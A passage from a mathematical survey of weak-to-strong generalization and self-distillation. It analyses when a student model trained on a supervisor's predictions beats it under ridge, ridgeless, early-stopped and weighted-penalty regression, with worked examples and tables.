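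For v = 1, two fits with a penalty of 0.1 are equivalent to a single fit with a penalty of 0.21, which is close to the optimal 0.25. Two fits with a penalty of 0.2 are equivalent to one of 0.44, so the student overshoots the optimum by more than the supervisor fell short of it. The student does better than the supervisor when their common penalty is below about 0.147. Between 0.147 and 0.25, it does worse even though the supervisor is under-regularized. Whether a student with the same penalty improves therefore depends on how the total shrinkage compares with the optimum.

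### Refitting on the same inputs

Research on self-distillation, in which a model learns from the predictions of another model of the same kind, had already found that repeated fitting strengthens regularization. In *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) analysed a form of penalized regression that includes kernel methods. Each round selects the function with the smallest penalty among those whose average squared error on the current labels is within a fixed tolerance. That function's predictions on the same training inputs become the labels for the next round.

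Each round multiplies the predictions along a principal direction of the training sample by v/(v + c), where v measures how strongly the sample represents that direction. Here c acts as the penalty and depends on the tolerance and the current labels. If c stayed constant, factors of 0.9 and 0.5 would become 0.81 and 0.25 after a second fit, and 0.59 and 0.03 after a fifth. The weaker directions fade first, so fewer and fewer directions contribute to the predictions. Mobahi and colleagues conclude that a few rounds can reduce overfitting, while further rounds lead to underfitting. Eventually the labels are so small that predicting zero meets the tolerance, and the solution becomes zero.

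The identities in Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, yield an exact condition for a gain when both fits use the same inputs and the same ridge penalty. Write R(λ) for the supervisor's excess risk as a function of its penalty. If the student trains only on the supervisor's predictions, its own predictions are

f_s = f_t + λ·(df_t/dλ).

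The student thus moves in the direction in which the supervisor's predictions would change if its penalty increased. Expanding the squared error gives

gain = −λR′(λ) − D(λ),

where R′ is the slope of R and D is the misfit ‖f_s − f_t‖². The first term is positive when a slightly larger penalty would have helped the supervisor, and the student gains if this term exceeds the misfit. At the best ridge penalty the slope is zero, and the student loses by exactly the misfit. This holds for any training set and any target. It even holds if the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, provided that R and D refer to the test distribution.

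In the running example with a common penalty of 0.1, the first term is 0.040 and the misfit is 0.017. The student's excess risk is therefore 0.237, compared with 0.244 for the student with fresh inputs and 0.236 for a single model with the best penalty. A second fit on the supervisor's own inputs shrinks most in the noisy directions where that sample varied least, which a student with fresh inputs cannot do. But a student that reuses the inputs can still overshoot. With a common penalty of 0.2, the misfit of 0.037 exceeds the first term of 0.017, and the excess risk increases from 0.238 to 0.258.

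Dang and colleagues plot the error of such a student on two public regression datasets and on image features from a pretrained network. The student improves on the supervisor only over a range of small penalties.

Most self-distillation research gives the student more information than weak-to-strong training does. Dang and colleagues mainly study students whose labels combine the true labels, with weight 1 − ξ, and the supervisor's predictions, with weight ξ. Because ridge predictions depend linearly on the labels, the student's risk is a parabola in ξ. At ξ = 0 the student trains on the original labels and is identical to the supervisor, so the best ξ gives a strict improvement whenever R has a nonzero slope. This best weight is

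ξ* = −λR′(λ) / (2D(λ)).

For an under-regularized supervisor, ξ* is positive and can exceed 1. In the running example, it is about 1.20 at a penalty of 0.1, so the best mixture gives the true labels a weight of −0.20. Dang and colleagues credit Das and Sanghavi (2023) with finding that weights above 1 can be optimal when label noise is high. They also describe how Pareek and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to several rounds, with a new penalty and mixing weight in each.

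For an over-regularized supervisor, ξ* is negative. The student's labels then exaggerate the difference between the true labels and the supervisor's predictions, which restores some of the signal that the penalty removed. A student in weak-to-strong training cannot do this because it has no true labels, so ξ is fixed at 1. Since the parabola is symmetric about ξ*, this student improves on its supervisor only if ξ* is greater than 1/2. The guarantee of improvement at every suboptimal penalty therefore does not carry over to weak-to-strong training.

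### No penalty at either stage

In these examples both models have a penalty, so explicit regularization could still explain the gain. Zeinalpour and Najafi remove the penalty in their first model, Case I. Supervisor and student are both ridgeless regressions on the same d features, and both train to full convergence. The inputs are Gaussian, and the i-th principal direction has variance i^(−α), so the variance declines faster when α is larger. The true coefficients are random and uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. The supervisor trains on n_t noisy labels and the student on n_s pseudo-labels for fresh inputs, where n_t and n_s are both less than d.

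The student selects the smallest coefficient vector that reproduces the supervisor's prediction on all n_s inputs. This vector is the part of β_t that lies in the span of those inputs, so

β_s = Pβ_t,

where P is the projection onto that span. If the student used the supervisor's own inputs, the projection would change nothing, because a ridgeless supervisor's coefficients already lie in their span. Fresh inputs span a different subspace, and the student loses whatever part of β_t lies outside it.

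On average, this loss is greatest in low-variance directions. Zeinalpour and Najafi show that the expected fractions retained in the d directions add up to n_s, and that a higher-variance direction never retains a smaller expected fraction than a lower-variance one. For example, with one pseudo-label and two directions of variance 9 and 1, the average fractions are 3/4 and 1/4. On average, the projection shrinks but does not eliminate the coefficient in every direction, including the n_s with the highest variance, so it removes both signal and noise.

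For large d, the average fraction retained in a direction of variance v is v/(v + τ_s), where τ_s solves

Σ v_i/(v_i + τ_s) = n_s.

This is the ridge filter again, with the number of pseudo-labels setting the strength of the shrinkage. The supervisor's value τ_t solves the same equation with n_t on the right-hand side. If n_s = n_t, then τ_s = τ_t, so the two models have the same implicit penalty and differ only in their samples and labels.

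### Why the student gains without a penalty

Suppose first that n_t and n_s are fixed fractions of a large d. With α above 1, most of the target's variance lies in the first few directions, and both models recover these almost perfectly. The effect of lost signal on the gain shrinks in proportion to d^(1−α). The supervisor's remaining error comes from the label noise it fitted, and this noise accounts for the entire gain in the limit, so the limiting gain is zero if the true labels contain no noise.

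Let R be the supervisor's excess risk in this limit. The supervisor's error is spread over a number of directions comparable to d. When n_s is a small fraction of d, this is far more than the student can learn from n_s examples, so the error acts like random label noise with variance R on the student's inputs. With this spectrum, such noise gives ridgeless regression an excess risk of (α − 1)R when the sample is large but still much smaller than d. The gain is therefore close to (2 − α)R. The student's excess risk is half the supervisor's at α = 1.5 and a fifth higher than the supervisor's at α = 2.2.

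This explains the change at α = 2 in the main theorem of Zeinalpour and Najafi, which covers larger fractions as well:

- For α above 1 and up to 2, the student gains at every fixed ratio n_s/d between 0 and 1, however little noise the true labels contain, as long as there is some. This includes n_s = n_t.
- For α above 2 and up to 1 + √2, or about 2.41, the student gains only if n_s exceeds a critical fraction of d.

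The behaviour for steeper spectra is only partly known. In both cases the gain disappears as n_s approaches d and the student begins to copy its supervisor.

At α = 2, n_t = n_s = d/2 and σ = 0.5, the limiting formula gives an excess risk of 0.476 for the supervisor and 0.401 for the student. Always predicting zero would give 1.64, so the supervisor has learned a good deal, but a student fitted the same way still has about 16% less excess risk.

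This supervisor is still badly under-regularized. Its best ridge penalty is σ²/n_t, and with that penalty its excess risk would tend to zero as the sample grows. Case I thus shows that a student can improve on its supervisor without an explicit penalty or a different training recipe, but not that it can improve on a well-tuned supervisor in this setting.

With a power-law spectrum, the directions that an overparameterized student loses contain mostly noise, and losing them can be why the student outperforms its supervisor. This result also qualifies an observation by Moniri and Hassani, who treat the lost information as a handicap that the student's regularization penalty has to offset.

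### Very few pseudo-labels

If n_s stays fixed while d grows, the lost signal no longer vanishes. It adds about C·n_s^(1−α) to the student's excess risk, where C = [(π/α)/sin(π/α)]^α. For α between 1 and 2 and little label noise, a student with one pseudo-label does worse than its supervisor, and the gain becomes positive when the noise removed exceeds the signal lost. This happens at roughly

n_s = [C / ((2 − α)R)]^(1/(α−1)).

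With α = 1.5 and a supervisor whose excess risk is 0.1, the threshold is about 5,700 pseudo-labels. This number is negligible compared with d in the limit, but it could exceed the number of features in a real problem. For α above 2 and up to 2.5, no fixed number of pseudo-labels gives a gain if the noise is low enough. These fixed-sample results are less certain than those for fixed fractions of d, because they assume that the large-sample formulas still hold outside the range the underlying theorem covers.

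Zeinalpour and Najafi compared their formulas with simulations that used 400 features, 200 true labels and 1000 trials per setting. The table shows where the student improved on the supervisor.

| α | Noise variance σ² | Range with a gain, simulation | Range with a gain, formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | n_s above about 17 | n_s above about 15 |
| 1.8 | 2 | all n_s below d | all n_s below d |
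| 2.2 | 0.5 | n_s above about 38 | n_s above about 34 |
| 2.2 | 2 | n_s below about 3 or above about 29 | n_s below about 4 or above about 28 |

In all four settings, the range includes n_s = 200, where the student has as many examples as the supervisor. The last row also has a separate range at the low end because its supervisor does worse than always predicting zero. In the large-d limit, the supervisor's excess risk is about 4, compared with about 1.5 for predicting zero. A student with almost no pseudo-labels predicts values close to zero, so it improves on the supervisor without learning much about the target. When σ² is 0.5, the supervisor's excess risk is about 1.0, and a student with only a few pseudo-labels does worse than that.

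### When all directions have the same variance

Zeinalpour and Najafi remark that without a ridge penalty, no gain is possible if the inputs are isotropic, because the projection then weakens signal and error equally. This needs a qualification. Let ρ = n_s/d. A randomly oriented projection retains on average a fraction ρ of the squared length ‖β_t‖² and of the overlap ⟨β_t, β*⟩, so averaging over the student's inputs gives

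E‖β_s − β*‖² = ρ‖β_t − β*‖² + (1 − ρ)‖β*‖².

The student's excess risk is a weighted average of the supervisor's excess risk and that of predicting zero, so it is lower than the supervisor's exactly when the supervisor does worse than predicting zero. This explains why the unpenalized student with 416 pseudo-labels and σ = 2 improved on its supervisor in the earlier example. The weight on the supervisor's risk, ρ, was 0.832, so the student's excess risk was 0.832 × 1.33 + 0.168 × 1 ≈ 1.28.

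The general gain formula in the appendix of Zeinalpour and Najafi leads to the same condition. Their remark holds for large d under their scaling. Every true coefficient has variance 1, so with isotropic inputs the total signal grows with d. A fixed amount of noise then cannot make the supervisor worse than predicting zero if n_t/d stays fixed below 1. Under other scalings a gain is possible, but only over a supervisor that is worse than predicting zero. A power-law spectrum allows a gain over a useful supervisor because the projection tends to keep the directions that contain most of the signal.

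### The version of the claim that holds

When a student and its supervisor share the same recipe, the accurate condition for no gain is that the student learns the same predictor as the supervisor. Ridgeless regression meets this condition when the student has at least d fresh inputs or reuses the supervisor's inputs. Ridge regression with a positive penalty does not, and neither does ridgeless regression on fewer than d fresh inputs.

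No student can achieve a lower expected risk, whatever its inductive bias, if the supervisor is already the best predictor in a feature space they share or the posterior mean given all the information available to both models. When neither this condition nor the previous one holds, repeating the same training procedure can add shrinkage that an under-regularized supervisor lacked, but it can also shrink the estimate too much.

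## How does a shorter training time act as a difference in regularization?

A student can also shrink its supervisor's coefficients without a penalty term by stopping training early. This leaves the coefficients in low-variance directions close to zero, which helps if those directions contain most of the supervisor's errors.

### The filter set by training time

Suppose that pseudo-labels are unlimited and that the student starts from zero and takes gradient steps of size ε on half the average squared error. In a direction of variance v, each step closes a fraction εv of the gap between the student's coefficient and the supervisor's. After k steps, the fraction (1 − εv)^k of the gap remains. If the steps become very small while the training time τ = kε stays the same, this fraction approaches e^(−vτ). The result is the early-stopping formula from before, applied to the supervisor's coefficient:

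β_s = (1 − e^(−vτ))·β_t.

Training in this limit of very small steps is known as gradient flow. The ridge filter, v/(v + λ_s), has the same value in a given direction if

λ_s = v/(e^(vτ) − 1).

Ali and colleagues prove that gradient flow on any training sample solves a penalized least-squares problem with this penalty in each principal direction of the sample. The penalty is close to 1/τ where vτ is small and almost zero where vτ is large. No single ridge penalty matches it in every direction, but λ = 1/τ comes close in the low-variance ones. The table shows how much of a coefficient each method keeps when λ = 1/τ.

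| vτ | Kept by early stopping | Kept by ridge with λ = 1/τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 1.8 | 83% | 64% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 91% |

Early stopping always keeps at least as much of the coefficient as ridge does, and at most 30% more, near vτ = 1.8. In the last row, ridge discards about 2,000 times as much of the coefficient as early stopping does, even though the difference in what they keep looks small.

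Ali and colleagues use the 30% limit to bound the error of a model trained on noisy true labels. At every τ, the expected squared error of the early-stopped coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with λ = 1/τ. This holds for any features and any target. For excess risk on new inputs, they prove the same bound only on average over targets with no preferred direction. For such targets, the lowest risk with early stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times the lowest with ridge. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the two lowest risks differed by 0.4%.

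These results limit how much worse early stopping can be than ridge, but not how much worse ridge at λ = 1/τ can be than early stopping when the target has a preferred direction. If the signal lies in a few high-variance directions, ridge can still remove part of it when the early-stopped model has learned nearly all of it.

If the supervisor also stopped early and both models had ample data, their two factors multiply. Any student that stops before it has finished copying the supervisor therefore adds some regularization, even if its training is no shorter than the supervisor's.

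### A supervisor with too few features

Medvedev and colleagues apply this filter to a supervisor whose error comes entirely from having too few features. The supervisor is a random-feature network with M features, fitted to unlimited, noiseless true labels. The student is the same kind of network but much wider, and infinitely wide in the theory. It starts from zero and trains on unlimited pseudo-labels by gradient flow.

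To outperform this supervisor, the student must have features of its own, because the supervisor already makes the best use of the features it has. The student's training must also stop early, because otherwise the student would copy the supervisor.

In the linear version, each feature is a randomly weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose the target is x_1, an input with variance 1, and there are a million irrelevant inputs with variance 0.0001 each. The irrelevant inputs are the noise directions, although the labels contain no noise. The supervisor has 10,000 features.

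The variances of the noise directions add up to 100, so on average only about 1% of a feature's variance comes from x_1. The supervisor weights each feature roughly by the amount of x_1 in it, so the x_1 parts add up in the weighted sum while the noise parts partly cancel. The resulting predictor has a coefficient of 0.990 on x_1 and a random coefficient of magnitude about 0.01 on each noise input. Each noise coefficient adds about 0.00000001 to the excess risk, but a million of them add 0.0097. The shortfall in the x_1 coefficient adds only 0.0001, for a total of 0.0098.

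This division of the error follows from a general rule. Write b for the supervisor's coefficient on x_1 and R for its excess risk. Because the supervisor is the best predictor in its feature space, its error is uncorrelated with its prediction, and so

E[f_t²] = E[f_t·f*] = b, and R = 1 − b.

The missing signal contributes (1 − b)² = R² to the supervisor's excess risk R, and the noise directions contribute the remaining R − R². A student that kept the supervisor's signal but none of its noise would therefore have an excess risk of R².

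Early stopping comes close to this. As the student's width grows, the randomness in its features averages out, and the principal directions of its feature space become the inputs. The filter then applies with v = 1 for the signal and v = 0.0001 for the noise.

| Training time τ | Signal coefficient kept | Noise coefficients kept | Student's excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0.01% | 0.14 |
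| 9 | 99.99% | 0.09% | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 100% | 1.0% | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 9.5% | 0.0002 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 0.0040 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 99.995% | 0.0098 |

At τ = 9, the student's excess risk is about a hundredth of the supervisor's. A student that stops before τ = 2.4 does worse than the supervisor because it has not learned enough of the signal. After that, it does better at every finite time, but the gain shrinks toward zero as its noise coefficients approach the supervisor's. The student's training loss can't be used to decide when to stop, since it keeps falling while the student copies the noise.

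The example also shows that the match λ = 1/τ can be misleading. A ridge student with λ_s = 1/9 removes 10% of the signal coefficient, which raises its excess risk to 0.012, more than the supervisor's. Ridge can still work well here with the best penalty, about 0.002, which is roughly fifty times smaller than 1/9 and gives an excess risk of 0.00016.

### Quadratic improvement in the linear model

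Theorem 3.2 of Medvedev and colleagues generalizes this example to k signal directions with variance 1. The other d − k directions have variance (d − k)^(−2/3), and the supervisor has M = (d − k)^(2/3) features. The example has k = 1 and d − k = 1,000,000. If d is large enough relative to k and the student trains for a time proportional to log M, then with probability at least 0.99 the student's excess risk is at most of order k·R², up to logarithmic factors.

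In simulations of the case k = 1 for a range of supervisor sizes, with d = M^(3/2), the ratio of the student's risk to R² at a well-chosen stopping time approached 1 as M grew. This matches the value predicted by the division into R² and R − R². The student's advantage shrank with longer training.

In Theorem 3.2, both models' risks go to zero as the networks grow. In Theorem 3.3, the supervisor's risk R stays roughly constant, and the student's is at most 100R². This bound guarantees a gain only if R is below 0.01, but the constant 100 is far from tight. In the same setting, the variance of each noise direction goes to zero as d grows, which leaves ample time to learn the signal before the noise. The student's risk can therefore approach R², so a supervisor with an excess risk of 0.5 could train a student with a risk near 0.25.

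### Nonlinear random features

Theorem 3.1 covers features of the form max(u·x, 0), where u is a random weight vector. This function, known as ReLU, is common in neural networks. Inputs and weight vectors are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and the target is an even polynomial of degree at most k, to which a linear function may be added. If M is at least of order d^(2k), then with high probability a suitably stopped student has an excess risk of at most

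C·R/√M,

up to logarithmic factors, where C depends on d and k. The ratio of the student's risk to the supervisor's therefore goes to zero as the supervisor grows.

To express this limit as a power of R, Medvedev and colleagues need to show that the supervisor's risk does not fall too quickly with M. They do this by assuming Gaussian universality, meaning that the expected risk stays the same if Gaussian variables with the same variances replace the nonlinear features' principal components. For d above 200, the assumption implies that R is at least of order M^(−1.02). Then 1/√M is at most of order R^0.49, and the student's risk is at most of order R^1.49. The exponent therefore depends on an assumption that experiments support but no one has proved in this setting.

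Their simulation used 32 input dimensions, a linear target, supervisors with 16 to 256 features and a student with 16,384. As training continued, the ratio of the student's risk to the supervisor's first fell and then returned to 1. At the best stopping times, the student's risk scaled as the supervisor's risk raised to a power above 1.49. The theorem's exponent requires more than 200 dimensions, so this 32-dimensional result suggests that the effect is not confined to very large networks.

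Both theorems follow from a more general one that does not require the supervisor's features to be random. Suppose that the target has variance 1 and lies entirely in the K highest-variance directions of the student's feature space. Let κ be the share of the supervisor's error that is guaranteed to lie outside those directions. Theorem 6.5 then implies

R_s ≤ [1 − (1 − v²τ²)κ]·R + e^(−wτ)/(2 − e^(−wτ)),

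where R_s is the student's excess risk, w is the lowest variance among the K signal directions and v is the highest variance outside them. The first term is the supervisor's error that the student still copies, and the last is the signal that it has not yet learned. A good stopping time needs wτ to be large while vτ is small, which requires a steep drop in variance just below the signal. In the linear example κ is 0.99, and at τ = 9 the theorem guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.00016.

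### The stopping window

The general theorem gives only an upper limit. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derive formulas for both models' risks at every stopping time, in the setting of Medvedev and colleagues. The supervisor's small number of features acts like a ridge penalty ν, which solves

Σ v_i/(v_i + ν) = M.

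This is the equation for the effective penalty of a ridgeless model, with the number of features in place of the number of examples. On average, the supervisor keeps a fraction v/(v + ν) of the true coefficient in a direction of variance v. In the example with a million noise directions, ν is 0.0099.

The student's risk is the sum of a squared bias and a variance. The bias is the error that remains after averaging over the supervisor's random features, and the variance comes from the supervisor's particular draw of those features. As training continues, the bias falls and the variance rises, so early stopping helps when most of the bias disappears before the variance has grown much.

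For ReLU features on the sphere, the directions are spherical harmonics, which are polynomial patterns grouped by degree. Degree 1 contains the linear functions, and higher degrees vary more rapidly over the sphere. ReLU features contain no patterns of odd degree above 1. There are on the order of d^k patterns of degree k, each with a variance of order d^(−k−1), so the student learns them after a training time of order d^(k+1). A supervisor with M = d^α features can learn patterns of degree below α.

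Suppose the target has a single degree k_0 below α. The supervisor's risk is then of order d^(k_0−α), and Oliveira and Paquette show that stopping the student's training at the right time reduces its risk to the order of the square of the supervisor's. For these targets, the exponent relating the two risks is therefore 2 instead of 1.49. Medvedev and colleagues prove that no student of this kind can improve on that order.

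The window of useful stopping times opens when the student has learned degree k_0 and closes when it reaches degree α, where the supervisor's capacity ends. Most of the supervisor's random error lies around that degree. Let γ be the highest degree that the student has learned when it stops. The exponent stays at 2 up to γ = (k_0 + α)/2. Beyond this point it is

(3α − k_0 − 2γ)/(α − k_0),

which falls to 1 at γ = α, where the student has copied the supervisor's error. A target of degree 2 and a supervisor with M = d^5 features give a supervisor risk of order d^(−3). Stopping after degree 2 gives a student risk of order d^(−6), but stopping after degree 4 gives only d^(−5).

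Oliveira and Paquette also claim that stopping anywhere in the window gives the full improvement for every target of maximum degree k_0. This contradicts their formula for the exponent, as the example of stopping after degree 4 shows. Stopping late in the window still gives an improvement that grows with d, but a smaller one.

### Targets with several components

The dependence on timing becomes a problem when different parts of the target need different stopping times. Oliveira and Paquette consider a target whose variance is almost entirely in degree 2, with a share of order d^(−5) in degree 4. The supervisor again has d^5 features and a risk of order d^(−3). If the student stops before it learns degree 4, the missing component adds an error of order d^(−5). If it trains long enough to learn that component, it also copies the supervisor's random errors in degree 4, which are of the same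 order. The best student therefore has a risk of order d^(−5), which is the supervisor's risk raised to the power 5/3, although each component alone would allow an exponent of 2.

Early stopping also cannot restore signal that the supervisor failed to learn. If the supervisor has only d^3 features and the degree-4 component accounts for a share of order 1/d of the target's variance, the supervisor learns the degree-2 component well but almost nothing of the degree-4 component. Its risk is of order 1/d, and so is the best student's. The student can remove the supervisor's errors in the degree-2 component, but this improves the risk by a constant factor at most.

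The linear example has the same limit. Suppose one of the million low-variance inputs were relevant and accounted for 0.001 of the target's variance. With ν = 0.0099, the supervisor would learn only about 1% of that input's true coefficient. The student could not recover the rest at any stopping time, so its lowest excess risk would be about 0.0011 instead of 0.0001.

The ReLU results assume that the networks' actual risks approach the formulas as d grows. This assumption combines Gaussian universality with a claim about random fluctuations that Oliveira and Paquette do not prove for two-stage training. Their simulations in 8, 16 and 28 dimensions, with a degree-2 target and M = d^3, agree closely with the formulas. The theory also assumes an infinitely wide student, and a student of finite width would add random error.

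### One pass through the pseudo-labels

An analysis that assumes unlimited pseudo-labels and very small steps omits the error a student makes when it learns from a finite sample. Wu and colleagues include this error by training both models with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the coefficients after each example. The supervisor makes a single pass through N noisy true labels, and the student makes a single pass through n pseudo-labels. Training starts with a chosen step size and repeatedly halves it. The student has its own initial step size, γ_s.

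In this setting, the student's steps add up to a training time of about

τ = 2γ_s·n/log₂ n.

Theorem 1 of Wu and colleagues divides the directions at a cutoff k*, which is determined by a number δ below 1/2. The student inherits the supervisor's full error in the k* highest-variance directions. In the remaining directions, the theorem limits the inherited error to a small multiple of δ². These directions have vτ at most δ/2, so the gradient-flow filter would keep at most a fraction δ/2 of each coefficient. The theorem therefore describes the same filter for a finite number of noisy steps.

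For weak-to-strong training, Wu and colleagues assume that both models can represent the target and that the target lies entirely in a limited number of high-variance directions. The supervisor's error in the other directions is then noise from its own training. In the work of Medvedev and colleagues, the error comes from missing features instead, but an early-stopped student removes both kinds of error in the same way.

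Theorem 4 states that the student has a lower expected risk than the supervisor for every n above some threshold n_0. This is compatible with the fact that a student trained to convergence copies its supervisor, because a larger n doesn't have to mean a longer training time if the student takes smaller steps. For example, increasing n from 1,024 to 1,048,576 leaves τ unchanged if the initial step size becomes 512 times smaller. The additional pseudo-labels then reduce the student's own sampling error without moving the cutoff. With a fixed step size, τ would grow without limit and the gain would eventually disappear.

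Theorem 5 estimates the size of the gain when the variances fall as a power of their rank, with the i-th largest proportional to i^(−α). The student inherits an error of order k*/N from the directions it has learned, which grows with the cutoff. The limit on the error it inherits from the remaining directions falls as the cutoff grows. The best stopping point balances the two. If supervisor and student have the same α, the supervisor's risk falls with N at the rate N^(1/α−1), and the student's risk falls faster by a factor of

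N^(−2/(2α+1)),

up to logarithmic factors. With α = 2, for example, the supervisor's risk falls as N^(−0.5) and the student's as N^(−0.9). A hundredfold increase in true labels would reduce the supervisor's risk by a factor of 10 and the student's by a factor of about 63.

Wu and colleagues present the case of equal α as a corollary on self-distillation, since supervisor and student can then have the same features. The student still has its own sample size and step size, and its advantage depends on stopping much earlier than the supervisor. With α = 2, the supervisor learns a number of directions of order N^0.5, while the student's best cutoff is of order N^0.1. A student with the supervisor's sample size and step size would learn about as many directions as the supervisor and inherit its error in all of them. Its risk might still be somewhat lower, but would not fall at a faster rate than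 the supervisor's.

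## What changes when the features or the shape of the penalty differ?

A single ridge penalty or stopping time distinguishes between directions only by how much the inputs vary along them. A student can also favour some directions by penalizing them less or by using different features. It can then improve on supervisors that a plain ridge student cannot, including a supervisor whose own penalty is optimal.

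### A weighted penalty is a different feature map

Weighted ridge regression replaces λ‖β‖² with λ‖Γ⁻¹β‖², where Γ is a fixed matrix. If Γ is diagonal with entries g_1, …, g_d, the penalty is λ Σ (β_i/g_i)², so increasing g_i reduces the penalty on β_i.

Moniri and Hassani point out that a student with a weighted penalty gives the same predictor as ordinary ridge regression on the features Γx, where Γ is a symmetric matrix. Substituting β = Γα turns the prediction β·x into α·(Γx) and the penalty into λ‖α‖². The student also corresponds to a two-layer linear network in which the first layer, Γ, is frozen and only the second layer is trained.

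With unlimited pseudo-labels and a diagonal Γ, the student's filter in a principal direction of variance v is

v·g² / (v·g² + λ_s).

For v = 1 and λ_s = 1, the student keeps half of the supervisor's coefficient. If g = 3, it keeps 90%. As long as no g_i is zero, the student can still express the same predictors, and the only change is which ones the penalty favors. Setting g_i to zero removes feature i, which is equivalent to giving it an infinite penalty.

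### A student that favours one direction

In their second setting, Moniri and Hassani keep the isotropic inputs and the plain ridge supervisor, but give the student the matrix

Γ = I + d·bbᵀ,

where b is a vector of length 1. This matrix multiplies the component of the input along b by 1 + d and leaves the rest unchanged. With d = 500, the penalty along b is about 251,000 times lighter than elsewhere, so it is practically absent. The alignment ζ is the absolute cosine of the angle between b and the target β*. It is 1 if b points along the target (or directly opposite) and 0 if the two are perpendicular. Moniri and Hassani interpret b as something the student learned in pretraining on related tasks.

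Their Theorem 8 gives the limiting difference in test error:

L_s − L_t → Δ − ζ²·Δ_Γ.

Here Δ is the difference for a plain ridge student with the same penalty, from Theorem 4. With the supervisor's overlap B = 1 − λ_t·m_{t,1}, the expression for Δ_Γ simplifies to

Δ_Γ = 2λ_s·m_{s,1}·B(1 − B) + λ_s²·m_{s,2}·B².

Neither term can be negative, so favouring the direction never hurts the student in this limit. This holds even if the direction is useless, because a single direction contains only about 1/d of the supervisor's noise. The set-up can't show that favouring more directions is also harmless, and a student that favours many wrong ones could do worse than one with a plain penalty.

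### Improving on an optimally tuned supervisor

A student can improve on a supervisor at λ* only if it has additional information about the target, and b provides that information. The running example with σ = 1 shows how the student uses it.

At λ* = 0.25, the supervisor's squared length A and its overlap B are both 0.764, so shrinking the whole vector cannot help. If ζ = 0.8, the true coefficient along b is 0.8 and the supervisor's is 0.61, with almost no noise. The rest of the supervisor's vector has a squared length of 0.390 but overlaps with the target by only 0.275. This part is too long, and the best multiplier for it is 0.275/0.390, or about 0.70. The supervisor could not make this correction because, without b, it had no prior information that one direction held more signal than another.

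With unlimited pseudo-labels and λ_s = 0.42, the student keeps the coefficient along b and multiplies the rest by 0.70. Its excess risk is 0.202, compared with 0.236 for the supervisor. If b pointed exactly along the target, the student could discard everything else and reduce its excess risk to 0.056. It could not reach zero, because it cannot restore the signal along b that the supervisor's penalty removed.

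### How much alignment is enough?

For a supervisor at λ*, Theorem 8 implies that the student gains exactly when

λ_s·m_{s,2}/m_{s,1} < 2ζ²(1 − B)/(1 − ζ²B).

The left side is the ratio from the plain ridge criterion. When the student has more pseudo-labels than coefficients, this ratio goes to zero as λ_s does, so every positive ζ allows some gain. Moniri and Hassani remark instead that the student never outperforms the supervisor when ζ is small. They base this on a plot of the student's error against its penalty, with 2000 pseudo-labels, a supervisor at λ*, and ζ values of 0, 0.68, 0.89 and 0.98.

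The table gives the lowest excess risk that Theorem 8 allows for any student penalty. The supervisor's is 0.236 throughout.

| Alignment ζ | Student with 2000 pseudo-labels | Student with 416 pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.364 |
| 0.3 | 0.2358 | 0.350 |
| 0.68 | 0.225 | 0.288 |
| 0.89 | 0.173 | 0.199 |
| 0.98 | 0.089 | 0.091 |

The remark is correct for ζ = 0, the only small value in the plot. With 2000 pseudo-labels and small positive ζ, the gain is approximately 0.03·ζ⁴, which is too small to matter in practice. At ζ = 0.1 it is about three millionths, and it requires a student penalty near 0.001. Even at ζ = 0.68, the gain of 0.011 would be hard to see in a plot of total test error, which is about 1.24 for the supervisor. The simulated points in that plot also come from single trials. For very small ζ, the limiting formula is unreliable because a random direction in 500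 dimensions typically has an alignment of about 0.045.

When there are fewer pseudo-labels than coefficients, the student improves on the optimal supervisor only if ζ exceeds a threshold. With 416 pseudo-labels, the ratio on the left cannot fall below 0.705, and the threshold is about 0.84. Below that threshold, the favoured direction still reduces the student's error, but not enough to offset the error from the 84 directions that the student's inputs do not span.

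Moniri and Hassani also vary both penalties and compare the formula in Theorem 8 with simulations averaged over ten trials. The first comparison uses 2000 pseudo-labels and ζ = 0.8, and the second uses 416 pseudo-labels and ζ = 0.88, both with σ = 1. The simulations match the formula closely, and in both cases the student outperforms some over-regularized supervisors. According to the formula, the student can outperform its supervisor for supervisor penalties up to about 0.80 in the first case and 0.46 in the second. A plain ridge student could do so only below 0.25 in the first case and never in the second.

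### Features that only partly overlap

A student may also lack some of the supervisor's features. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this case with ridgeless regression. The supervisor's features span a subspace of dimension d_t and the student's span one of dimension d_s. Both models have more training examples than dimensions. Either set of features can nearly express the target, so most of the supervisor's error comes from label noise.

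The overlap d_∩ is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. A direction in both subspaces adds 1, a direction in one that is perpendicular to the other adds 0, and a pair of directions 60 degrees apart adds 1/4.

With Gaussian features, the noise in the supervisor's predictions has variance

σ²·d_t / (n_t − d_t − 1),

and each of the d_t directions contributes an equal share. The student then fits the supervisor's predictions on n_s fresh inputs by least squares, which projects the n_s pseudo-labels onto a space of dimension d_s. Noise in a shared direction already lies in this space, so the student copies it in full. To the student, noise in an unshared direction looks like random label noise that has nothing to do with its features. A projection onto d_s dimensions keeps on average a fraction d_s/n_s of the squared length of such noise. Adding the two parts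 gives Dong and colleagues' formula for the student:

σ²/(n_t − d_t − 1) · [d_∩ + (d_s/n_s)·(d_t − d_∩)].

For example, let d_t = 100, σ = 1 and n_t = 1,101, so each direction of the supervisor contributes 0.001, for a total of 0.100.

| Student's dimension d_s | Overlap d_∩ | Student's noise variance, 1,000 pseudo-labels | Unlimited pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.0145 | 0.010 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.0525 | 0.050 |
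| 100 | 10 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

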